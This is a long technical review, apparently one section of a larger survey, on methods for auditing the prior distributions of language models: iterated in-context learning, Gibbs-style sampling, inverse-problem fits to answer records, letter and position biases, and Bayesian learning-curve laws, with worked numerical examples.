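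Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied chains of Bayesian learners that share a prior P(h) over hypotheses and a likelihood P(d | h). Each learner sees data d, draws a hypothesis h from its posterior, and uses h to generate data for the next learner. As the chain grows, the probability that a learner holds h converges to the prior probability P(h).

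The proof first shows that the prior is stable. If one learner's hypothesis h′ is a draw from the prior, the probability that the next learner chooses h is

Σ_d P(h | d) × [Σ_h′ P(d | h′) P(h′)] = Σ_d P(h | d) P(d) = P(h) × Σ_d P(d | h) = P(h)

The bracket is P(d), the overall probability of the data. By Bayes' rule, P(h | d) P(d) equals P(d | h) P(h). The probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to one, so summing over d gives P(h). Once the hypotheses follow the prior, they therefore keep following it.

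The chain also has to reach this state from other starting points. Griffiths and Kalish showed that the chain is a Gibbs sampler, a standard algorithm that draws from a joint distribution by repeatedly redrawing one variable given the others. Here the joint distribution is P(d | h) P(h), and the learner redraws the hypothesis given the data, then the data given the hypothesis. The starting point stops mattering as long as the chain can move between all hypotheses. If the data always identify the hypothesis with certainty, the chain stays at its first hypothesis.

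The distribution an auditor gets depends on which part of the chain they record. *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations* notes that recording the hypotheses gives the prior, while recording the data gives the prior predictive distribution. In a coin chain, the prior is a distribution over biases and the prior predictive is a distribution over numbers of heads.

### The experiments on GPT-4

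*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) replaced the succession of learners with repeated calls to GPT-4, whose weights stayed fixed. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), by contrast, each generation of a model trains on text from the previous one. The GPT-4 results are now mainly of historical interest, since the model is old and later work has questioned the coin result.

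In one task, the prompt gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. The experimenters drew the next age at random between 1 and GPT-4's answer, then asked again about a man of that age. They repeated this for 12 steps in each of 100 chains, at a temperature of 1, the setting at which a model samples from its unaltered probabilities. The 100 final answers formed the recovered prior.

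In the coin task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten tosses and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The next ten tosses came from a coin with the predicted share of heads. Over repeated rounds, the predicted shares moved towards the extremes, and most ended near 0 or 1. People produce a similar pattern in such experiments.

The causal task described a gene that some background cause can switch on and a protein that may also affect it. GPT-4 saw how many of 16 DNA fragments were active without the protein and how many of 16 were active with it. It then estimated the strengths of the background cause, w₀, and the protein, w₁. To generate the next data, the experimenters assumed that the probability of activity with the protein is

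1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁) if the protein promotes activity

w₀(1 − w₁) if the protein prevents it

The chains settled after seven or eight steps, and the recovered priors looked similar to human ones. Zhu and Griffiths compared the two by eye because the human data were available only as published figures. The priors also looked similar in four other cover stories about causes that promote an effect.

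This task included the only test of the recovered priors' predictions. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 for new causal judgments from samples of 8, 16 or 32 fragments, then compared them with the forecasts of three Bayesian models, each with a different prior: the recovered one, a uniform one, and a "sparse and strong" prior from psychology, which favours a single strong cause. The error in the table is the root-mean-square difference between forecasts and judgments.

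| Effect of the protein | Measure | Uniform | Sparse and strong | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes activity | Correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Promotes activity | Error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Prevents activity | Correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Prevents activity | Error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The recovered prior did best on three of the four measures, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller error for preventive causes. Most of the differences between these two priors are small. Judgments from two or three fragments would have been a sharper test.

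For six everyday quantities, including film revenues and baking times, the most common values in the recovered priors matched those in people's priors. GPT-4 did better than people on the reigns of pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate. The chains took between 2 and 11 steps to settle, and the film revenue chains, which took 11, had only one step left.

### Forecasts without a known prior

Zhu and Griffiths also applied the method to events about which GPT-4 often refused to speculate. For example, they gave GPT-4 a year in which human-level AI had arrived and asked when superhuman AI would follow. They then drew a new year for human-level AI uniformly between 2024 and the answer, and asked again. The median answer was 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

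These dates may be weak evidence of what GPT-4 expects. A model that always answers "ten years after human-level AI", with no view about the date of either event, could produce a similar result. If told that human-level AI arrives in 2100, it answers 2110, and the next question uses a random year between 2024 and 2110. On average, each draw moves the chain halfway back to 2024, and each answer adds ten years. The answers settle at a median of about 2043, close to GPT-4's 2042 for superhuman AI. Chains that started near 2200 would settle at the same median, so convergence would not show that the answers reflect the model's expectations.

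### Learners that give the likelier answer

The convergence proof requires the learner to draw its answer at random from its posterior, but people and models often give their best answer instead. Griffiths and Kalish use an example with two hypotheses to show how much this difference matters.

Hypothesis A has prior probability 0.6 and hypothesis B has 0.4. Each learner passes on a single symbol, "a" for A or "b" for B, and the symbol is wrong with a known probability. If this error rate is 0.1, a learner that sees "a" gives A a posterior probability of 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93. A learner that sees "b" gives A a posterior probability of 0.06 / 0.42, or about 0.14.

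A learner that samples from these posteriors moves from A to B with probability 0.148 and from B to A with probability 0.222. The chain therefore spends 0.222 / (0.148 + 0.222), or 60 per cent, of its time at A, which is the prior probability of A.

A learner that always gives the likelier answer chooses A after "a" and B after "b". It switches only when the symbol is wrong, which happens equally often in both directions, so the chain settles at 0.5. The result would be the same for any prior on A between 0.1 and 0.9.

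If the error rate is 0.45, the symbol is such weak evidence that even after "b", the posterior probability of A is 0.27 / 0.49, or 0.55. The learner therefore always chooses A, and the chain settles at 1.0. The same prior of 0.6 can look like indifference or certainty, depending on the error rate.

Lowering a model's temperature has a similar but weaker effect. For a choice between two single-token answers, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds.

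| Error rate | Samples from the posterior | Temperature 0.5 | Always gives the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

An auditor can check whether the learner samples from its posterior by changing how informative the data are. The end state stays the same if it does, but otherwise usually shifts.

### False priors in coin chains

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, argue that a similar failure could explain the U-shaped coin prior. They consider a learner that always predicts the same share of heads it has observed, so after seeing seven heads in ten tosses, it always predicts 70 in 100.

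The chain still changes because the next ten tosses are random. A coin with bias 0.7 might give eight heads, so the next prediction is 80. Once a set of tosses comes up all heads or all tails, the prediction is 100 or 0 and never changes again. Every chain eventually reaches one of these values, so the histogram has spikes at 0 and 100, even though the learner never favoured extreme coins. Cui and Yu call this result a "false prior".

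If the learner repeats the frequencies it sees, the average share of heads across chains doesn't change, so a chain that starts with three heads in ten ends at all heads with probability 0.3. The final distribution therefore depends on the starting point. If the learner instead samples from its posterior, chains should converge to the same distribution wherever they start, so comparing chains from different starting points tests which kind of learner it is.

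Cui and Yu ran the test on six models:

- GPT-4o-mini behaved much like the learner that repeats frequencies, and its final distribution depended on the start as predicted.
- Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet always converged to a hump centred on 0.5.
- Llama-3.1-70B always converged to a distribution weighted towards low shares of heads.
- GPT-4o almost always ended at all heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could not get stuck at that end.
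- Gemma-2-2B avoided predicting 100 heads, so it ended at the opposite extreme.

In the lifespan task, every model reached a similar distribution from all starting points.

If a chain's result depends on where it starts, that is good evidence that the chain has not recovered a prior, but a result that doesn't depend on the start is weaker evidence that it has. The learner that always gave the more likely answer settled at 0.5 or 1.0 from any starting point. GPT-4o also passed the test, yet Cui and Yu don't interpret its result as a belief that coins always land heads. They acknowledge that a deterministic learner could pass, but argue that in practice passing usually indicates some kind of prior.

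Even then, the prior could have a different shape from the histogram. Suppose a learner with a uniform prior always answers with its posterior mean, which is (heads + 1) / 12 after ten tosses. The starting point of its chain eventually stops affecting its answers, but their standard deviation settles at 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the uniform prior, and they all lie between 1/12 and 11/12. A hump around 0.5, like those of the two Claude models, may therefore be partly due to the model answering with an average.

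A more direct check is to repeat one prompt many times. Suppose a learner has seen seven heads in ten tosses and samples from its posterior under a uniform prior. Its predictions for the number of heads in the next 100 tosses should have a standard deviation of 13 or 14. A model that answers 70 almost every time is not sampling from a posterior like this, whatever its temperature.

Zhu and Griffiths list their coin chains as having converged after one step, although the answers kept spreading outwards. They tested convergence in the causal task with a Mann–Whitney test, which mainly detects whether one set of answers tends to be higher than another. This test could easily miss a symmetric spread from 0.5 towards 0 and 1. Auditors should compare the whole distribution of answers from step to step.

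### Letting the model supply every step

In iterated in-context learning, the auditor generates the data and must choose a likelihood. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) let the model generate everything. Their method starts with values for a set of variables, such as a cat's breed, coat, age and hours of sleep. At each step, it removes one value and asks the model to fill it in given the others, listed in random order. After many steps, the sets of values follow a stable distribution.

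This distribution is a true joint distribution of the model's beliefs only if the model's answers are consistent with one another. Otherwise, it is a compromise between them. Choi and colleagues prove that the answers are consistent if the order of the variables makes no difference, but they stress that it generally does.

For instance, a model may give A the same value as B 90 per cent of the time when asked for A, but choose B by a fair coin toss when asked for B. No joint distribution is consistent with both behaviours. The two values agree 90 per cent of the time just after the model redraws A, 50 per cent just after it redraws B, and 70 per cent overall if each step picks a variable at random. The association an auditor measures would therefore depend on how they run the procedure.

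The compromise can still be useful. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B judged whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. Its accuracy was 53 per cent when it judged each solution separately, 79 per cent when it judged 64 in random order in a single pass, and 89 per cent when it repeatedly revised its judgments. This suggests that models contain knowledge that a single pass fails to bring out. But the result is only indirect evidence that the final distribution is a prior, because accuracy on mathematics doesn't depend on getting the probabilities right.

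### Settings that change the answer

Temperature should normally be 1, and the auditor should turn off any setting that removes improbable tokens. Predictive Monte Carlo is especially sensitive to these settings because errors accumulate along the sequence. For the coin learner with a uniform prior, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of heads after a first head from 2/3 to 4/5. Later tosses reinforce the lead, so almost every long sequence ends up nearly all heads or nearly all tails.

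Sampling at a temperature of 1 does not undo the effects of post-training. Choi and colleagues asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B for random whole numbers from 0 to 99. When asked for one number at a time, both versions favoured some numbers. Filling in missing numbers one or a few at a time largely corrected the base model's biases, but the tuned model's persisted. If a developer releases both versions, an auditor can run the same procedure on each to see how much post-training has narrowed the output.

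An alternative for tuned models is to show them two candidate values and ask which is more plausible. Choi and colleagues derive a rule for accepting or rejecting candidates that gives the right distribution if the model's preferences match its probabilities. They also had models decide whether to bet on a candidate, but the 8-billion-parameter model seemed to accept or reject at random. A larger model that reasoned step by step did better.

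Burn-in is the number of early steps that the auditor discards because they still depend on the starting point. More informative data require a longer burn-in. In the two-hypothesis example with an error rate of 0.1, a sampling learner that starts at B comes within 0.01 of the prior after nine steps. With an error rate of 0.01, it needs about 100 steps. After 12 steps at that lower error rate, the probability of A would be 0.24 if the chain started at B and 0.84 if it started at A. Auditors can speed up a chain by giving less data at each step, and they can check that it has settled by comparing chains started from opposite extremes. Choi and colleagues chose their burn-in by rule of thumb and list the lack of formal convergence checks as a limitation.

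The number of chains limits the precision of the result. With 100 independent final answers, an estimate of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.05. One long chain gives more answers, but neighbouring ones resemble each other, so 1,000 steps of the two-hypothesis chain with an error rate of 0.1 give about as much precision as 230 independent draws. Each question should go into a fresh conversation, because the proof relies on the learner seeing only the latest data.

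Assuming the wrong likelihood can distort the result even if the learner samples perfectly. Suppose the learner's likelihood gives each symbol a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, but the auditor makes symbols wrong 30 per cent of the time. The chain then settles at 0.55 instead of 0.6. If the auditor never sends a wrong symbol, the chain settles at 0.67. An auditor can reduce this risk by describing in the prompt exactly how the data are generated, and can repeat the chain under another plausible likelihood to see how much the result changes.

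The prompt's wording also affects the result. Cui and Yu, who followed Zhu and Griffiths's procedure, told models that they were taking part in a psychology experiment and that their task was to "evaluate the bias in a coin". A sensible reader would take this as a hint that the coin is biased. At best, the chain then recovers the prior of a model that has read this sentence, which may differ from the model's prior for a coin in an ordinary story. Running the chain with several wordings shows how much the result depends on the prompt.

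### Choosing between the two methods

Both methods work through an ordinary text interface, without access to the model's weights or token probabilities.

| | Predictive Monte Carlo | Iterated in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | Long sequences of observations | Short answers about the task |
| What the auditor supplies | A way to compute the task from a sequence | A likelihood that generates the next data |
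| Main assumption | Forecasts settle along each sequence | Answers are random draws from the posterior |
| Scale of the main experiment | 450,000 tosses for 1,000 draws | 1,200 answers for 100 draws |
| Typical failure | Drift or forgetting takes over long sequences | The model gives its best answer instead of a random one |
| How to detect it | Sequences of different lengths give different priors | Repeated answers vary too little, or the result changes with the amount of data |
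| Evidence that it recovers a prior | Matches known priors in small transformers | Resembles human priors, with one test on new judgments |

Predictive Monte Carlo suits models that reliably continue a sequence, such as base models and small networks trained on known tasks. It requires no assumption about how the model turns beliefs into answers, because it uses only samples from the model's forecasts. Iterated in-context learning suits chat models, which answer questions more naturally than they continue raw data. It also avoids long sequences, but it requires the auditor to generate data in a way that matches the model's assumptions.

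In coin audits, agreement between the two methods doesn't guarantee that they are right, because both can fail in the same way. A model that forgets old tosses generates sequences of all heads or all tails, and a model that repeats observed frequencies produces chains that end at the same extremes. Both procedures would then suggest a prior concentrated near 0 and 1. An auditor can test for such a prior with a single toss. Under a Beta(0.05, 0.05) prior, which has this shape, one head raises the forecast for another to 0.95. For a learner that starts from a uniform prior and forgets as quickly as the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the forecast rises only to 0.76.

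## Fitting a prior to recorded answers and learning curves

Sampling a prior requires new answers collected in a particular way. But auditors often start with a record of answers from an earlier evaluation, and they can solve for the prior that best explains it. The calculation is quick, but it returns a prior for any record, including one from a model that merely favours the letter A.

### Solving for the prior

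In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell treat this as an inverse problem, which means inferring a hidden cause from its noisy effects. Taking logarithms turns their product of shared prior and prompt evidence into a sum. One answer serves as the reference. For every other answer, the auditor records the log of its probability divided by the reference's. For prompt i, the model is

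y_i = u + δ_i + noise

where y_i is the observed log-ratio, u is the log-ratio under the prior, and δ_i is the evidence that the prompt provides. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The method also assumes that u is probably not far from zero, by giving it a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and precision τ (precision is one divided by variance). The best estimate of u then minimises

(1 / 2σ²) × Σ (y_i − u − δ_i)² + (τ / 2) × u²

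Cheng and colleagues minimise this numerically, but one can also do it by hand. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ (y_i − δ_i − u) = σ²τu. With m prompts, the left side contains u exactly m times, so

u = Σ (y_i − δ_i) / (m + σ²τ)

The variance of this estimate is σ² / (m + σ²τ).

If the prompts favour no answer, every δ_i is zero, and the estimated prior is the average log-ratio of the model's answer preferences multiplied by m / (m + σ²τ). This factor is slightly below one, so it shrinks the estimate slightly towards equal preferences.

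For example, suppose a model reads four scraps of text that are too short for their language to be identified, and gives a probability that each is French, Spanish or Italian. Italian is the reference.

| Scrap | French | Spanish | Italian | log(French / Italian) | log(Spanish / Italian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.95 | 0.69 |
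| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sum | | | | 4.65 | 1.79 |

The scatter between scraps suggests a noise variance of about 0.2. With τ = 1, dividing the sums by 4.2 gives log-ratios of 1.11 and 0.43. Turning these back into probabilities gives a prior of 0.54 on French, 0.28 on Spanish and 0.18 on Italian. Without the shrinkage, the prior on French would be 0.56. The 95 per cent interval for the odds of French over Italian is about 2 to 4.6.

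Now suppose that scraps 1 and 3 contain a letter pattern that is twice as likely in French as in the other two languages. Each of these scraps then has a δ of log 2, or 0.69, for French. The sum for French falls to 3.27, and its prior falls from 0.54 to 0.46. An auditor who overlooked the pattern would have counted its effect as part of the prior.

Cheng and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data with a known prior over 26 answers and prompts that favoured two of them. It recovered the prior closely, whereas a plain average of the answers did not. But they gave the algorithm the exact evidence in each prompt, which nobody knows for a real model. In all their experiments on language models, they assumed that the prompts favoured no answer.

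### Random ciphers and stereotypes

The simplest of these experiments used a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. There are 26 possible shifts, counting zero. The team generated 200 strings of random letters, told the models that each was text encrypted with a Caesar cipher, and asked for the shift. Because the strings contained no message, they gave no evidence for one shift over another.

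None of the three small models spread its answers evenly across the possible shifts. The 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 concentrated on a few shifts, mostly low ones, and the larger version strongly favoured a single shift. Cheng and colleagues suggest a link to the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Llama 3.2 3B had a flatter prior with more weight on high shifts.

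The name "Caesar cipher" suggests a shift of 3, even if the strings give no evidence about the shift. Some of the preference could also be for certain numbers, regardless of what they stand for. An auditor could check this by asking for the letter that replaces "a" instead of the size of the shift. If a model writes "13" as two tokens, the probability of "1" as the first token also includes every number from 10 to 19. To get the probability of a shift of 1, the auditor needs to multiply by the probability that the model stops after that digit.

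The second experiment used the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't specify which of two people did something, so the correct answer is that it's unknown. Cheng and colleagues sorted the answer options into three types (stereotyped, against the stereotype, and unknown) and fitted a separate prior for each of six topics, including age and religion.

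BBQ's usual bias score for ambiguous questions amounts to the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers against the stereotype. Very different models can therefore get the same score, as these invented numbers show.

| | Stereotyped | Against | Unknown | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that usually guesses | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Model that usually abstains | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

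The larger Gemma model showed this pattern on disability and religion, where its scores were similar. On disability it seldom chose "unknown" and put substantial weight on both other answers, whereas on religion it mostly chose "unknown" and the little remaining weight leaned towards the stereotype. The smaller Gemma model often split its weight about evenly between stereotyped and opposite answers. That split would give a score near zero, which would look harmless even though the model's answers about people had no basis.

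The three average answer shares would show these useful distinctions just as well, because the Bayesian method adds only a little shrinkage and an interval when the evidence is set to zero.

### Letter and position habits

The BBQ prompts labelled the options A, B and C, and Cheng and colleagues read the models' probabilities for those letters. A habit of choosing one letter can therefore be mistaken for a prior over answers. Suppose a model has no preference among the three kinds of answer but gives the letter A twice the weight of B or C. If the "unknown" option comes first in 60 per cent of questions and each of the others in 20 per cent, the formula gives "unknown" a prior of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. The size of this error depends on how evenly the benchmark places the options, and the paper reports no test with the options reordered.

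A model's habit of favouring certain answer letters can be strong. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-30B 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread equally over four letters. It chose A 35 per cent of the time and D 16 per cent. Its accuracy on the full benchmark was 68 per cent when they moved every correct answer to A and 41 per cent when they moved them all to D.

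A model may favor option A because of its letter or because it comes first. Zheng and colleagues separated these two biases by changing the labels. For GPT-3.5-turbo, accuracy varied across positions with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters, so that A could label any position, only reduced this to 5.1, but removing the letters reduced it to 1.0, so the bias was mostly toward letters. Other models, including Llama-30B, still had a clear position bias without letters.

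The correction has the same form as the inverse-problem method. It treats the probability of a letter as a prior on the letter multiplied by the model's probability for the content of the option beside it, so the logs of the two terms add. If the auditor rotates the options so that each appears once beside every letter, averaging the log probabilities by option removes the effect of the letters, and averaging them by letter removes the effect of the content. With three options, this takes three times as many queries.

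Under rotation, a model that always answers A, whatever the content, will seem to have a perfectly even prior over the options. The interval may be too narrow to reveal the problem. If the model gives A a log weight 5 higher than the other letters, the 95 per cent interval around even odds after 1,000 queries extends only from about 0.8 to 1.3.

The flip rate detects this case. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) defines it as the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the options are rotated. A model that always answers A has a flip rate of 100 per cent. The paper proves that, under balanced rotation, the unevenness of a model's letter choices equals its flip rate multiplied by its positional skew, which measures how unevenly the answers to the flipping questions fall across letters.

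Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, flips were concentrated on questions where the top two options had similar probabilities. This is a problem for audits of priors because auditors pick questions where the evidence favours no option, and a preference for certain letters can most easily decide the answer to those questions. Dividing out an estimated letter prior made the letter choices more even but removed almost none of the flips. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of them, partly because the combined answers were consistently wrong. An auditor who applies either correction should therefore still report the flip rate.

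A low measured habit on an ordinary benchmark is weak evidence that a model lacks the habit. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an experiment on four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only where accuracy was roughly between 60 and 95 per cent. Above that range, the questions were too easy for a habit to affect the answers, a limit that ambiguous questions don't have.

An auditor can also check a fitted prior against written answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares an instruction-tuned model's most probable letter with the answer the model writes. When the two disagree, the written answers are more robust to reordering, according to the summary in *Bits or permutations?*. If a prior fitted to letter probabilities disappears when the auditor scores written answers, it was probably a prior over letters.

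### Fitting a learning curve

A record of answers to prompts with no examples gives only one point on a model's learning curve. With more examples, the auditor can see how quickly the model moves away from its initial preference. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the whole curve. If a model sees n examples of a task, the probability it gives to the correct next answer is

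p(n) = [ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn + 1) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn + 1)] / [ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn)]

The denominator is the total weight on all tasks after n examples. The numerator is the same sum, but with each task's weight multiplied by the probability that the task gives to one more correct answer.

| Symbol | Meaning | What it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| ρ₊ | Prior on the true task | Starting height and delay before the rise |
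| ρ₋ | Prior on the other tasks | The same, since only the ratio matters |
| P₊ | Probability of the correct answer under the true task | Final height |
| P₋ | Probability of the correct answer under the other tasks | Starting height and speed |
| K | Number of Bayesian updates that one example is worth | Speed |

The formula gives the two-coin learner's forecasts after n heads in a row when P₊ = 0.8, P₋ = 0.2, the priors are equal and K = 1.

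The derivation treats all examples as identical, so each one multiplies the odds by the same factor. K partly adjusts for examples that contain many tokens or little information. When fitting several tasks at once, Arora and colleagues use one set of priors for all the curves. Five tasks would need 25 probabilities, one for each pairing of a task that produces examples with a task that explains them. But they give each explaining task a single probability for all examples from other tasks, which cuts the total number of parameters from 31 to 16.

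Even a good fit to one curve may leave the prior uncertain. Both learners in the table have P₊ = 0.8, but their other parameters differ. The first has a prior of 0.9 on the true task, with P₋ = 0.2 and K = 1. The second has a prior of 0.7, with P₋ = 0.644 and K = 6.4.

| Examples | Prior 0.9 | Prior 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.740 | 0.753 |
| 1 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| 2 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| 3 | 0.799 | 0.799 |

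The prior odds are 9 to 1 in one case and 7 to 3 in the other, yet the curves differ by at most 0.013. This is because the model already gives the true task a higher probability at the start, so the flat lower part of the curve, which would determine P₋, never appears. Curves for tasks with a low initial probability are more informative. Joint fits to several tasks are also more informative, because the same priors must fit all the curves.

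### Known priors and fine-tuned models

Arora and colleagues tested the law on small transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic corpus with five equally common hidden concepts. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform, matching the corpus, and came closer to uniform when each example was longer. This is encouraging, although a method that tended to return uniform priors regardless of the training data would give a similar result.

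They also compared the law with formulas that make no Bayesian assumptions, including a power law, in which the gap to the final level shrinks as a power of the number of examples. The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors divided by the average probability.

| Formula | Fitted to the whole curve | Fitted to the first 5%, tested on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
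| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Logistic curve | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Bayesian law with all 31 parameters | 0.0269 | 0.1820 |

All five formulas describe a complete curve about equally well, so a close fit is almost no evidence that the model is Bayesian. They differ more in how well they predict from the first 5 per cent of the curve. The Bayesian law has an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law, and the version with 31 parameters does worst despite its excellent fit to the whole curve. With the first 10 or 20 per cent, however, the Bayesian law was the best only for transformers with three or four layers, and a rival did better for those with eight or more. Arora and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is compatible with the Bayesian reading but does not prove it.

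The parameters are more useful when an auditor compares a model before and after further training. The team fine-tuned the GINC models on text from one of the five concepts, using amounts from 1 to 100 per cent of a set period of pretraining. Light fine-tuning moved the prior strongly towards that concept but changed the models' knowledge of the other concepts much less. In the formula, ρ changed before P₊ did. A lightly fine-tuned model starts with the wrong task but still reaches nearly its old accuracy after enough examples. Heavier fine-tuning also degraded the models' knowledge. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted.

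Prior and knowledge were less clearly separated under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones. DPO lowered the models' probabilities even for correct answers under the favoured concept. Averaged over all amounts of training, the law's error on whole curves rose from 0.028 to 0.070 after ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.085 after DPO, so the fitted priors are less reliable in both cases. On released chat models, the Bayesian law fitted about as well as its rivals, and the fits suggested that instruction tuning had mainly lowered the prior on discouraged behaviour without removing the ability to learn it from context.

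### The prior a model states and the prior it uses

In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) tested whether the prior a language model gives when prompted for it matches the one it uses in context. The prior is a distribution over the weights of a linear model, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure.

To get the stated prior, they asked a language model for its best guess of the mean and standard deviation of each weight, using 100 wordings of the task, and combined the answers. To get the prior used in context, they asked the model to make predictions for 25 random patients as a linear model would, without showing it any real outcomes, and then computed the weights that best fitted those predictions. Repeating this five times with each of the 100 wordings gave a distribution of weights.

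For GPT-3.5-turbo, the two distributions differed on all five medical datasets. The team measured the difference with the energy statistic, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 1. For scale, two bell curves of equal width score 0.19 if their centres are one standard deviation apart and 0.46 if two apart.

| Dataset | Energy statistic |
|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | 0.39 |
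| Diabetes | 0.38 |
| Breast cancer | 0.31 |
| Heart disease | 0.18 |
| Hypothyroidism | 0.15 |

The weights the language model used in context were often close to zero, as if it had little information about which features mattered. But the priors it stated were informative. On the infection data, which were private and so not in the language model's training text, a linear model that started from the stated priors reached good accuracy more than six months earlier in the study than one that started from an uninformative prior. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the language model had the relevant information but could not use it when predicting.

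Two features of the experiment complicate this reading. The temperature was 0.1, so each set of answers showed little of the model's own uncertainty, and much of the spread in the recovered weights probably came from the changes in wording and input. GPT-3.5-turbo was also poor at the arithmetic. Even when the team gave it the formula for the outcome, 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃, its predictions were inaccurate and seldom negative. Calculation errors may therefore explain some of the gap between stated and used priors, and a stronger model might show a smaller gap.

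The gap still matters for an audit, because a stated prior can be accurate about patients and wrong about the model.

### Which functions a model expects

Capstick and colleagues told the model to use a linear rule. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) instead examines which kinds of function a model expects when nobody specifies one. The researchers showed Qwen-3 models up to 49 input-output pairs and asked for the output at a new input.

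Their candidate priors were Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Each has a kernel, a rule for how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related. The squared exponential kernel produces very smooth curves, the Matérn ½ kernel produces jagged ones, and two other Matérn kernels lie in between. For each kernel, the team computed the Bayesian forecast from the same examples and then the likelihood of the model's answer under that forecast. They took the kernel with the highest likelihood as their estimate of the model's prior.

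With one input variable, the answers were most likely under the jagged kernel; with two, under an intermediate kernel; and with three or four, under the smoothest. Taken at face value, these results mean that the models' prior favors rough functions in one dimension and smooth ones in higher dimensions.

But the method failed a test on a learner with a known prior. When Akata and colleagues replaced the language model with a Gaussian process that used the smooth kernel and ran it on smooth functions, the analysis still favoured the jagged kernel. Jagged kernels make wider forecasts, so a miss lowers their likelihood less. Suppose an answer lies 0.1 from the centre of both forecasts, and the standard deviation is 0.03 under the smooth kernel and 0.3 under the jagged one. The log-likelihood is then −3.0 under the smooth kernel and 0.2 under the jagged one.

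To correct for this, the team added the same extra variance to every forecast, estimated from all the errors together, which makes the comparison depend more on where the forecasts are centred. Smoother kernels then did better for some of the functions shown, which partly reverses the one-dimensional result. The preference for functions that vary over short distances remained. The safest conclusion is that the models' answers contain some information about their prior over functions, but that the roughness this prior favours in one dimension is unsettled.

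Fine-tuning on smooth functions made the models' answers more likely under smooth kernels, but some of that change may have come from greater precision. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning raised the likelihood under every kernel, which Akata and colleagues attribute to less noisy predictions. A shift in the prior would change the kernels' likelihoods relative to one another.

### Judging a fit

The Gaussian-process result shows why the auditor should first try the analysis on simulated learners with known priors, including some that have only a letter habit and some that answer noisily.

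Next, the fitted prior should predict answers that were not used to fit it. The held-out prompts should add evidence or change the format, because an average of past answers is usually enough to predict the answers to similar prompts. In the language example, the prior favours French over Spanish by about two to one. If other tests show that the model treats a word as four-to-one evidence for Spanish, the auditor can predict two-to-one odds for Spanish when that word appears. For a learning curve, the auditor can fit the first few examples and predict the rest, as Arora and colleagues did.

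A fitted prior's prediction means little until it is compared with those of rival priors on the same data. The rivals should include at least a uniform prior and one that contains only letter or number habits. Capstick and colleagues compare candidates with the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one prior divided by its probability under the other. Suppose the model answers French six times, Spanish three times and Italian once on ten new scraps. The fitted prior gives this sequence about 5.8 times the probability that a uniform prior does, which is modest support for the fitted prior. If several priors do about equally well, the auditor should report all of them.

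Intervals need the most care because the usual ones cover only the variation that the auditor sampled. Cheng and colleagues take their narrow intervals as a sign that the data identify the priors well, but the cipher experiment used 200 strings in a single wording, so its intervals don't include the effect of rewording the question. Suppose a log-ratio varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 between strings and another 0.5 between wordings. With 200 strings in one wording, the reported standard error is 0.035, but the real one is about 0.50. Spreading the same 200 queries over ten wordings reduces the real error to 0.16.

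## Ambiguous examples as a test of which rule a model prefers

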